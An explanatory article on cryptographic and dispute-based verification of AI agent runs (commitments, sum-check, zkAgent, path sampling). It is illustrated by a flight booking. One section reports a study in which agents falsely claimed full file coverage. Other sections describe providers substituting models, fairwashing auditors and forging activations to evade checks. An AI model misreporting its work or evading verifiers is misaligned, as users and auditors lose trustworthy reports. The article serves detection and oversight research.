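# Verifying what AI agents do with zero-knowledge proofs and dispute mechanisms, and where verification stops

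## What is there to verify about an agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions to take on someone's behalf, such as searching websites, editing files, sending messages or paying for things. The person who hands over the task usually sees only the request and a short final report, and has to take everything in between on trust. Verifying an agent means giving that person, or a third party such as a bank or an auditor, evidence of what happened that does not depend on the honesty of whoever ran the agent.

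Two kinds of method offer such evidence. A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of cryptographic data showing that a computer carried out a stated computation correctly. The recipient checks it before relying on the result. Under a dispute mechanism, the recipient accepts the result immediately, and anyone who finds an error has a limited time to challenge it. Engineers developed both mostly for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement.

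*Right to History* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs of agent activity, separates the goals of knowing what an agent did, proving it to third parties, and checking that its actions stayed within authorised bounds. All three start from a record of the agent's actions.

### An agent run

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy a refundable flight from Lisbon to Berlin for at most $400, "at a convenient time". A travel company, the operator, runs the agent's software. The operator rents the language model from a provider and accesses it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

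The operator's software first sends the provider the traveller's request, its own standing instructions and a description of the available tools, here a flight search and a card payment. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model emits a structured request but executes nothing itself; other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model emits a search request, and the operator's software queries the airline's site. Say the site returns two refundable fares, $289 leaving at 06:05 and $372 leaving at 12:40. The software adds them to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the provider again. The model then emits a request to pay $372, and the software charges the card and adds the airline's confirmation to the conversation, which it sends to the provider once more. On this last pass the model requests no tool and writes a closing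 message to the traveller.

The agent run is everything in that sequence, from the instructions to the charge on the card. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) formalises the run as an execution trace, a list of steps (y, T). Here y is the text the model produced at that step, and T is a set of triples (t, x, r), where t is the tool, x is the input it received and r is the result it returned.

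No single party sees the whole run. The table below covers the case where the operator runs the tools itself and the provider keeps the model's reasoning private. OpenAI, for example, bills customers for the reasoning text a model generates before it answers but shows them at most a summary, according to its *Reasoning models* guide.

| Part of the run | Traveller | Operator | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
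| Instructions and tool descriptions | Own request only | All | All |
| Which model ran | No | Only the name the provider reports | Yes |
| The model's reasoning | No | A summary at most | Yes |
| Tool requests and visible text | The closing message | All | All |
| The search on the airline's site | No | Yes | Only the text the operator sends back |
| The card payment | The charge on the statement | Yes | Only the text the operator sends back |

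Some tools run on the provider's side instead. When an operator enables Anthropic's web search, Anthropic runs the searches and returns the results, so the operator too has to take them on trust.

An operator can still record much of what happens during an agent's run. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing framework, TRACE, that logs the exact context sent to the model before each call, every tool call and every changed file. For each run, it also logs both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because a name may not correspond to a stable underlying model. The operator cannot confirm from this log which underlying model ran.

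A more basic problem for the traveller is that the operator writes the log. Grigor and colleagues treat the agent's host as the main adversary. The host can swap the model, alter the inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, or run the agent several times and show only the run it likes. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

An agent's closing message is not reliable evidence of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not read every file, even though one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% either claimed full coverage or did not mention the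 missing files. The rate may not carry over to a task like booking a flight, which is shorter and easier to check, but nobody had tampered with these agents or told them to mislead.

### Six claims about one flight

When the operator tells the traveller that the agent did its job, it is making at least six claims:

1. The model that the operator named is the model that ran.
2. The model's outputs follow from its inputs.
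3. The price the agent read came from the airline's site.
4. The agent spent no more than $400.
5. The agent did nothing else with the card.
6. The agent chose well.

The first claim is hard to check because an API returns text and a label. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines providers that answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one. No single response reveals the substitution. A statistical audit can test whether many responses look typical of the named model, but honest providers also serve the same model in different ways, which makes the comparison less reliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. The paper notes that a failed fingerprint supports a suspicion of substitution but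 does not prove it.

One model can also be substituted for another openly. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that decline certain requests, and a developer can have the API automatically send a declined request to a different model. According to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the response then includes a note about the switch. The operator decides whether to tell the traveller.

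The second claim rules out tampering between input and output. If the model output a request to pay $289 and the operator's software changed it to $372, the claim is false even though the right model ran. The claim does not cover whether the output is true or sensible. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) emphasizes that a model can correctly compute a confident falsehood, and a proof of that computation will still pass.

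The natural evidence for the price would be a saved copy of the airline's page, which is easy to forge. TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, does not solve this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields meet, explains that a website does not sign the data it sends. It protects the data with a key that it shares with the visitor, so the visitor could have produced the same message. Even perfect evidence that the page came from the airline would show only that its site displayed $372, and the site could be wrong.

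Checking the spending limit takes only arithmetic once someone trustworthy supplies the amounts. The fifth claim is harder to check because it is negative. A log can show that a payment happened, but you can't tell from it whether a payment was left out. *Auditable Agents* (2026) models an audit record as a set of partial observations of the steps in a run, and such a record isn't guaranteed to cover every step. The card issuer's statement is a better source because it would list every charge. But the operator could keep the card number and use it a month later, so the traveller would have to say up to what date the claim should hold.

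The last claim depends on what "convenient" means. The agent paid $83 more to leave at 12:40 instead of 06:05. Many travellers would prefer that, but some would rather have kept the money. The traveller never gave a rule for weighing sleep against money, so no calculation can determine whether the choice was good. A claim is subjective, in this sense, if nobody agreed in advance on a procedure that would settle it. If the instruction had been "departing between 09:00 and 15:00", the claim would have been as easy to check as the spending limit.

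Because the six claims need such different evidence, readers learn little from the word "verified" alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that anyone using the word should say who did the checking, on what evidence, how separate the checker was from the actor, and when the checking stopped.

### Fixing the record

Most of the methods first use hash functions to make the record hard to change afterwards. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

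This makes a hash usable as a commitment. The operator publishes the hash of the fare list today and reveals the list later. Anyone can then hash the revealed list and compare. If the operator has since changed $372 to $272, the hashes will not match. When the data are easy to guess, as a price is, the operator adds a long random number before hashing, since an outsider could otherwise hash every plausible price until one matched. A provider can likewise commit to a particular model without disclosing it by publishing a hash of its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

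A Merkle tree extends the commitment to many records at once and lets the owner reveal them one at a time. This example uses four records from the flight run: the instructions (L1), the fare list (L2), the payment request (L3) and the airline's confirmation (L4). H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

- Hash each record: h1 = H(L1), h2 = H(L2), h3 = H(L3), h4 = H(L4).
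- Hash the results in pairs: h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4).
- Hash the pair: root = H(h12 ‖ h34).

The operator publishes only the root. When a bank later asks to see the payment request, the operator hands over L3, h4 and h12. The bank computes h3 from L3, then h34 from h3 and h4, then the root from h12 and h34. If the result matches the published root, L3 was among the records when the operator published it, and the bank has learned nothing about the instructions or the fares. The operator must supply two hashes along with the record when there are four records, ten when there are 1,024 and twenty when there are about a million.

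An operator can invent a fare list, commit to it and get a valid root, because a commitment fixes records whether or not they are true. An operator that commits only after the booking also has time to alter the records first. In the scheme of *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the agent's software therefore commits after every turn. Each new state contains the previous one, so a later change to the second turn would alter every commitment after it.

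### Proving and disputing

Showing that the committed records are also correct requires a proof. The prover claims a result, for instance that the function f gives y for the input u, and the verifier checks the claim. In the flight example, the prover would be the operator or the model provider, and the verifier would be the traveller or the bank. The proof systems considered here produce proofs so short that checking one takes far less work than computing f(u) again.

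Such a system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that if a claim is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted. Grigor and colleagues define this for attackers with realistic computing power, whose chance of success must become negligible as the system's security parameter, roughly the length of its keys, grows. The system needs both properties because a verifier could be complete just by accepting every claim, or sound just by rejecting every claim.

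Zero-knowledge proofs get their name from a third property, that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The operator could prove that it had charged no more than $400 without revealing the amount. In practice, people use the name for short proofs in general, and Allen and colleagues point out that many blockchain systems with "zk" in their names hide nothing.

One strategy is to prove every result before anyone relies on it. For large models, proving a result takes far more computation than producing it. The other strategy, optimistic verification, is to accept each result by default and check it only if someone objects in time. The objector, called a challenger, re-runs the computation and, if the results differ, submits a fraud proof, which is evidence that a specific step was wrong.

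Unlike a proof, optimistic verification raises the questions of when a result is safe to rely on and why anyone would be honest. A result reaches finality once nobody can overturn it. With a proof, this can happen as soon as the verifier accepts. With optimistic verification, it happens when the challenge window, the time allowed for objections, closes. Finality is stricter on a blockchain, where nobody can roll back a finalised transaction without breaking the assumptions on which the ledger rests, as Algithami (2026) stresses in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*. The party that claims a result has a financial reason to be honest, because it deposits a bond beforehand and loses some or all of it if a challenger shows that it cheated. This penalty is known as slashing.

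A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware alternative to both strategies. It is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which code ran. It adds little overhead; Allen and colleagues cite less than 7% for running a language model with eight billion weights. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and anyone with physical access to the chip, and researchers have broken such protections more than once.

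Much of this engineering comes from blockchains, where the need for it was acute. On a typical smart-contract blockchain, which runs programs as well as recording payments, computation is expensive because every validating computer re-executes every transaction. Moving the heavy work elsewhere saves money only if the validators can check the results, which both short proofs and dispute mechanisms let them do. Neither requires a blockchain. A traveller's laptop can check a zero-knowledge proof without a ledger. A dispute mechanism also needs a record that neither side can alter, a referee whom both accept, and someone to hold the bonds. A blockchain provides all three, but an escrow agent and an arbitrator named in a contract could do the same job if both sides trust them.

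## How can a proof show that a particular model produced an output, and what does it cost?

Two of the six claims about the flight booking, that the named model ran and that its outputs follow from its inputs, are about a computation. One zero-knowledge proof can establish both. The model provider acts as the prover because it holds the weights and runs the model.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the model's weights, x is the prompt (in the flight example, the whole conversation so far) and y is the output text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then either takes the most probable token, called greedy choice, or draws one at random. The seed r fixes the random draws.

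A provider that could choose the seed freely could run the model many times, pick the reply it liked best, and attach a valid proof to it. Solberg's system, Sable, therefore derives the seed from a number the client supplies.

### Committing to the weights

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights W, usually the root of a Merkle tree. Every later proof refers to this commitment, so the provider cannot produce a valid proof for a reply that came from a smaller model.

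If the weights are public, anyone can download them, recompute the root and confirm which model it stands for. If they are secret, the root shows only that the same weights ran each time, and the traveller still needs someone who has tested that model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider serves a biased model to users and an unbiased one to auditors. Even with secret weights, this fails if users and auditors check against the same root.

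### Turning the model into equations

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, computes weighted sums of them, and passes the results through nonlinear functions. The weighted sums are matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic.

Proof systems handle equations between whole numbers, while models normally use floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. The prover therefore works with a fixed-point version of the model, which stores each fraction as a whole number at an agreed scale. At a scale of 256, 0.37 becomes 95, because 0.37 × 256 is about 94.7, which rounds to 95. Squaring 95 gives 9,025 at a scale of 256 × 256, so the program has to divide by 256 to return to the original scale.

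Division is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the prover supplies the quotient, 35, and the remainder, 65. The equations then require that 9,025 = 256 × 35 + 65 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. Without the second condition, the prover could also claim a quotient of 34 with a remainder of 321.

The equations hold in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 1, because 15 is 2 × 7 + 1. Finite fields are useful because they keep numbers from growing too long. They also make random checks work, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points.

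Reduction is also risky because an equation can hold modulo p but be false for ordinary whole numbers. A prover working modulo 7 could claim that 3 times 5 is 1. Older systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT use primes so large that no value in the model comes near them. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433, which fits in a 32-bit machine word and makes the arithmetic much faster. But a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of that value, so Solberg must bound both sides of every equation to show that neither can reach p.

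### Checking a matrix product

A verifier can check a matrix multiplication with far less work than doing it again. Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and suppose the prover claims that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

- Br = (5 × 1 + 6 × 2, 7 × 1 + 8 × 2) = (17, 23)
- A(Br) = (1 × 17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143)
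- Cr = (19 × 1 + 22 × 2, 43 × 1 + 50 × 2) = (63, 143)

The two sides match. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145), and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

The verifier must choose r after the prover has committed to C. A prover who knew in advance that r would be (1, 2) could replace the bottom row of C, (43, 50), with (45, 49), because both rows give 143. With r = (3, 5), the true row gives 379 and the false one 380, so the verifier would detect the change. If the verifier chooses r after the commitment, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p.

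Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². With n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications for the schoolbook method and 50 million for the check.

### The sum-check protocol

To run this check, the verifier still has to read all of A, B and C. For a large model that means gigabytes of data, and a provider with secret weights would refuse to share them. The sum-check protocol, which underlies most of the systems discussed here, reduces the comparison to one value from each matrix.

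It starts by turning each matrix into a formula. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The formula A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the entries of A, so row 0, column 0 is 1 and row 1, column 1 is 4. In the same way, B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z and C(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz. Mathematicians call these formulas multilinear extensions. They are multilinear because no variable is squared, and they extend the matrices because they also have values at points where the matrices have no entry, such as x = 2.

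Matrix multiplication means that C(x, z) equals A(x, 0) × B(0, z) + A(x, 1) × B(1, z). Because this is true for every entry, it is also true at every other point. The protocol tests it at a random one:

1. The verifier picks x = 2 and z = 3. The claimed C gives C(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial q(y) = A(2, y) × B(y, 3) = (5 + y)(8 + 2y) = 40 + 18y + 2y².
3. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
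4. The verifier picks y = 4 and computes q(4) = 144.
5. The prover reveals that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, C(2, 3) would be 106, and the correct polynomial would fail because its two values add up to 100. The prover would need another polynomial whose values add up to 106, such as 40 + 18y + 8y². At y = 4 this gives 240 instead of 144. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so a false polynomial passes the check at a random y with a probability of at most 2/p.

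The prover could also lie about A(2, 4). A polynomial commitment prevents this by fixing a formula in advance, as a Merkle root fixes a list. The prover can then prove the formula's value at any point without revealing the rest.

For larger matrices, the formulas use one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the general protocol, which has one round per digit in the sum, so a sum over 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds. In each round, the prover adds up all the possibilities for the remaining digits and sends the result as a polynomial in the current digit. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, then fixes that digit at a random number.

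The check on one matrix product ends with a claim about a single value of the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs. The verifier tests that claim with another sum-check and repeats this layer by layer, from the reply back to the prompt and the committed weights, which it can check directly. Cryptographers call this the GKR protocol, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

### Looking up everything else

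Some steps in a model cannot be done with just a few additions and multiplications. The most important is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. Each layer's attention step uses it to set how much each token draws on every earlier one.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) handles such functions with tables of 65,536 precomputed entries. Its table for the exponential covers inputs from −8 to 8. The prover then only has to show that each input-output pair appears in the table. For GELU, another common function, the average error is 0.026%.

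To show this for many values at once, several systems use a method called LogUp, which compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table holds 2, 3 and 5, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 5. It commits to how often it used each entry: twice, never and once. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and checks that

1/(7 − 2) + 1/(7 − 2) + 1/(7 − 5) = 2/(7 − 2) + 0/(7 − 3) + 1/(7 − 5).

Both sides equal 0.9. If one of the looked-up values had been 4, which is not in the table, the left side would have been about 1.03. A dishonest prover could adjust its counts to fit one random number, but it has to commit to them before it learns the verifier's number.

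The finite field causes a problem here too. Modulo p, adding the same fraction p times gives zero, so p lookups of the same false value would cancel out. This can happen in practice because proving 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (weights), takes about 700 billion lookups, and p is only about 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about 1.07 billion and checks each group separately.

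Attention compares pairs of tokens, so the number of softmax inputs grows with the square of the text's length. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about a model's training, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time on models with between one and two billion parameters and 512 tokens of text.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the protocol so far, the verifier has to be online to pick random numbers. A traveller who wants to save a proof and show it to a bank next month needs one that doesn't require a live exchange. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the exchange by having the prover compute each "random" number itself, as a hash of everything it has sent up to that point.

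In the matrix example, a prover who replaces (43, 50) with (45, 49) changes the hash's input and so gets a new vector r. The false values almost certainly fail the check with that r. Sanjaya and colleagues stress that the hash must cover every earlier message. If it left out C, the prover could compute r first and then choose a false C that passes the check.

A prover working alone can also change something harmless and hash again until the resulting random numbers let a false proof pass. With a field of 101 elements, this would take about a hundred attempts, so the chance of success per attempt has to be tiny. Sable draws its random numbers from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, and Solberg puts the overall soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. That figure includes the protection added by a puzzle that requires the prover to compute about a billion hashes per attempt.

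Hashed questions can also fail when the proven computation has enough layers of arithmetic to contain the hash function. Sanjaya and colleagues adopt a fix from recent work, which is to give the computation fewer layers than the hash function and the commitment scheme combined.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM became the first well-known system to handle models of useful size, proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Anchuri and colleagues later ran its public code on a consumer graphics card. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, proving took 388.3 seconds and verifying 2.36 seconds. They took the proof size, 183 kB, from the zkLLM paper.

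The table compares this with later systems. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019; the version here has 124 million parameters.

| System | Model and text length | Hardware | Proving | Verifying | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | One RTX 3090 GPU | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| zkGPT, timed by Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 CPU cores | 147.7 s | 0.33 s | 109 kB | Yes |
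| zkComposer, Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 CPU cores | 30.6 s | 0.27 s | 269 kB | Yes |
| NanoZK, projected by Wang | GPT-2 | One GPU | About 14 min | About 6 min | 83 kB | Yes |
| Sable, Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB (141 MB) | No |

zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove GPT-2's output, about 1,560 times the 94.55 milliseconds the same machine took to produce it. Going from 16 cores to 192 only cut the proof time from 160.5 seconds to 147.7, because the cores spent their time waiting for memory.

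zkComposer splits the model into up to twelve groups of layers and proves them in parallel. Neighbouring proofs share one commitment to the activations that pass between them, so the prover cannot use different numbers on the two sides of the boundary. A provider short of memory can instead prove the groups one after another, which takes 288.5 seconds but cuts peak memory from 240.5 GB to 31.9 GB.

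NanoZK also proves each layer separately. Its GPT-2 figures are projections, because GPT-2 has a width of 768 activations per token and Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, where one layer took 94.2 seconds on a CPU.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Wang quotes 21.8 seconds for zkGPT on GPT-2 without giving the length of the text, while Sanjaya and colleagues measured nearly seven times that for 64 tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used a third system, DeepProve, on 32 CPU threads, and reports about 104 seconds for 16 tokens with the smallest GPT-2 and about 526 seconds with the large version. Independent measurements exist for a few systems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed a prover on a model with 0.27 billion parameters and got 57.1 tokens a minute on 24 CPU threads, 89% of the published rate.

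Sable, from November 2026, proves the outputs of a much larger model on much longer text. By Solberg's own measurements, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. The baseline is Solberg's own software for running the integer model, so the ratio is a poor guide to how proving compares with a commercial provider's heavily optimised servers. Longer texts still take more time per token to prove. Four separate texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds, while one text of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 398.

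Sable gives up small proofs and full secrecy for speed. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. For now, the system suits open-weight models and auditors who can handle files of more than 100 MB. The usual remedy is recursion, in which a second, smaller proof shows that the verifier would have accepted the first, but Solberg has built only parts of this.

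Anthropic's FlashProve, from the same period, does hide the weights. According to Solberg's paper, it proves the output of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. On one H100 GPU, it handles about 111 tokens per second in windows of 1,024 tokens, with proofs of about 18.8 MB. But by default, each proof checks only one token, the greedy choice that follows the window. It does not check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still verifies. Sable's proofs cover every generated token and the rule for when to stop. These comparisons come from Solberg, a competitor, who also lists what FlashProve does better.

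*FlashProve-Next* (2026) shows where proving may next become more efficient. One of its components proves a set of nearly 17 million lookup terms in 2.04 seconds, with a 30 kB proof. That time covers only one component, and proving a full reply requires several.

A delay of a minute or two before the card is charged might be tolerable for the flight booking. The provider has a harder decision, because proving every reply at Sable's ratio would take more than 40 times as much GPU time as computing the replies.

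### The proven model and the served model

Most providers run their models in floating point, where a result can depend on the software, the order of the additions, and which other requests the GPU is handling at the same time. A proof needs one definite answer, so it usually covers a fixed-point version of the model instead. The traveller could then hold a valid proof about a model slightly different from the one that wrote the reply.

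On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Solberg's integer version chose the same most probable token as the 16-bit floating-point original at 86.3% of positions. Many of the mismatches could be near-ties between two reasonable words. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For FlashProve, Solberg reports that the most probable token differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

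Wang found that NanoZK's lookup tables changed perplexity by less than 0.01%, but on models of at most 1.1 billion parameters. Perplexity is also an average over many tokens, so a small change in it doesn't rule out a different token at some point in the output. In an agent run, one changed token can switch the choice from the $289 fare to the $372 fare, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

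The clean solution, which Solberg argues for, is to serve the integer model itself, so that the reply and the proof come from the same function. Customers then get a slightly less accurate model. A provider that keeps serving the floating-point model can't prove its replies exactly, because the integer model would eventually choose a different token. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard than greedy choice. A looser standard gives a dishonest provider more tokens to choose from.

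### What soundness depends on

A proof's soundness depends on assumptions that vary between systems. All the systems assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. They also treat the hash's output as truly random, an idealisation called the random-oracle model.

The commitments to the weights and activations require further assumptions. NanoZK's rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could solve. Sable's rely on hashing and error-correcting codes. Some other schemes need public parameters computed from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves randomly chosen layers of models up to Llama-2-70B, uses such a scheme with self-generated test parameters. This is fine for benchmarking, but a real deployment would need parameters that the prover did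 not make.

The equations must also describe the model correctly, which Wang lists as a condition of NanoZK's soundness theorem. If a programmer forgets the rule that a remainder must lie between 0 and 255, wrong divisions will have valid proofs, and a verifier who only runs the checking program won't notice. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by checking the protocol by computer, as Anthropic did for FlashProve with the proof assistant Lean. According to Solberg, the programs that implement the protocol have only been tested.

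Under these assumptions, the remaining chance of error is negligible. Wang's bound for a 32-layer model is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

### Opening a few random paths instead

Anchuri and colleagues give up most of that certainty in return for speed. Instead of proving every step, the provider commits to all of them and the verifier looks at a few:

1. The provider runs the model and records every activation. It sends the reply and the Merkle root of this record.
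2. The verifier sends a random number, which determines a path through the network. The path starts at one output neuron (the unit that holds a single activation), moves to one of the neurons that feed into it, and continues back to the prompt.
3. For each neuron on the path, the provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, along with the hashes that link these numbers to the published roots.
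4. The verifier recomputes each neuron on the path and rejects the reply if any result is wrong.

If a neuron's inputs are 2 and 1 and their weights are 3 and −1, the weighted sum is 5, so a record that gives 7 fails the check.

Checking isolated neurons would work less well than checking a path. Similar models differ mostly in their later layers, so a random neuron from an early layer would often pass. A path always crosses the later layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

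On Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, compared with 388.3 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof on the same machine. Verification took 12.44 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 MB, roughly half of it weights and their hashes. The protocol works directly on the floating-point model, so it needs no integer version. The verifier must allow for small rounding differences, because too strict a tolerance would reject honest providers. Every check reveals some weights and activations.

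The security guarantee is also weaker. Anchuri and colleagues' theorem and experiments support only "other-model soundness", which covers a provider that runs a different model with clearly different outputs and honestly commits to that model's activations. The theorem assumes that models with different outputs also have different activations, and that a random path is likely to find the difference. The researchers tested both assumptions on Llama-2-7B and its chat-tuned version, whose weights differ by only about 5% on average. Across 25 texts, the gap between the two models' activations grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and never fell to zero.

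A cleverer provider could run the cheap model and then forge activations that fit the committed weights. The paper tested this attack using numerical optimisation and checked about 3.5 million paths. No forgery came closer than 0.373 to the activations it needed to match. The paper also tested swapping the most and least probable tokens in the true model's output, and every attempt left a detectable gap, the smallest being 0.031. These results cover only the attacks tested, and the paper says stronger ones may exist.

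Sampling random paths offers limited protection against a provider that can write any record it likes. If the provider falsifies a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. The verifier would need about 2,840 independent paths for an even chance of catching the change, and each path makes the proof larger. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

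This is still useful against a provider that routinely cheats to save money, since repeated checks will eventually catch it, and a large penalty can deter cheating even when the chance of being caught is small. It is less useful to a traveller who cares about one payment.

Designs between the two extremes prove some layers completely and skip the others, as *Seal, Then Sample* does and as Wang offers as an option in NanoZK. If an auditor checks 3 of 12 layers at random each time, a provider that tampers with one layer has a 75% chance of escaping detection once, but only about a 6% chance of escaping it ten times in a row. The auditor must choose the layers after the provider has committed to its activations. Wang also proposes checking the layers that affect the output most. This covers 64.7% of GPT-2's total sensitivity with half the proving work, while a random choice covers 54.3%. But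 if the provider can work out which layers will be checked, it can tamper with the rest.

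## Can a proof cover a whole agent run, with its tools and spending limits?

Each proof described so far covers one reply, showing that a model with given weights produces that text from a given prompt. The flight booking took three replies, and each prompt after the first also contained text from outside the model, such as the fare list, which the operator supplied. The provider could prove all three replies even if the operator had invented the fares.

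Some systems cover even less than one reply. zkGPT proves the computation behind a single token, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partial proof of concept. If the request to pay is 40 tokens long, a proof of the last token doesn't show that the model produced the other 39.

The proof also has to cover the choice of each token, because a provider that proved only the model's scores for the possible next tokens could still output any text. FlashProve checks one token per request by default, but Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers also tried checking every token of the reply and measured no difference in speed. This is due to a property of language models that also makes it feasible to prove a whole agent run.

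### One pass over the finished transcript

Most language models are transformers with a causal attention mask, which lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. The scores after the 640th token therefore depend only on the first 640 tokens, and adding more text doesn't change them.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, use this to prove a run of several steps at once. Suppose the flight run comes to 1,000 tokens:

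| Part of the transcript | Tokens | Who wrote it | What has to back it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | 1–600 | Traveller and operator | A commitment made before the run |
| Search request | 601–640 | Model | The proof of the model |
| Fare list | 641–800 | Airline's site | A proof of where it came from |
| Payment request | 801–840 | Model | The proof of the model |
| Airline's confirmation | 841–920 | Airline's site | A proof of where it came from |
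| Closing message | 921–1,000 | Model | The proof of the model |

When the run is over, the prover feeds the whole transcript through the model once. This pass reproduces the scores the model computed at every position while it was writing. For each of the 160 tokens the model wrote, the proof shows that the selection rule gives that token when applied to the scores at the previous position. The proof doesn't need to check selection for the other 840 tokens, because the model didn't write them.

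Proving the 160 tokens separately would take 160 proofs, each covering all the text before its token. Together they would cover 134,320 token positions, while the single pass covers about 1,000.

This works only if the earlier scores stay exactly the same, and the conversion to whole numbers can change them. If the prover set the scale from the largest activation in the text, a large value in the closing message could change the scale and therefore how the payment request is rounded. zkAgent derives its scales from the weights alone, which are the same for every input. Wang and colleagues also state that this conversion is complete for every input, meaning that an honest prover can always produce a proof, whatever the text.

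zkAgent covers both ends of the computation as well. At the start, the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. Without a proof of this step, a prover could start from numbers that match no actual text. At the other end, the proof covers decoding, which is the choice of the next token.

The single pass also requires a transcript that only grows. Agents on long tasks often fill their context window, and their software replaces old parts of the conversation with a summary. After that, the model no longer sees the full transcript, so one pass over it would give different scores from those the model acted on. The prover would need a new pass for each stretch between summaries, plus evidence of how each summary was produced. An agent that hands work to other agents also produces several transcripts.

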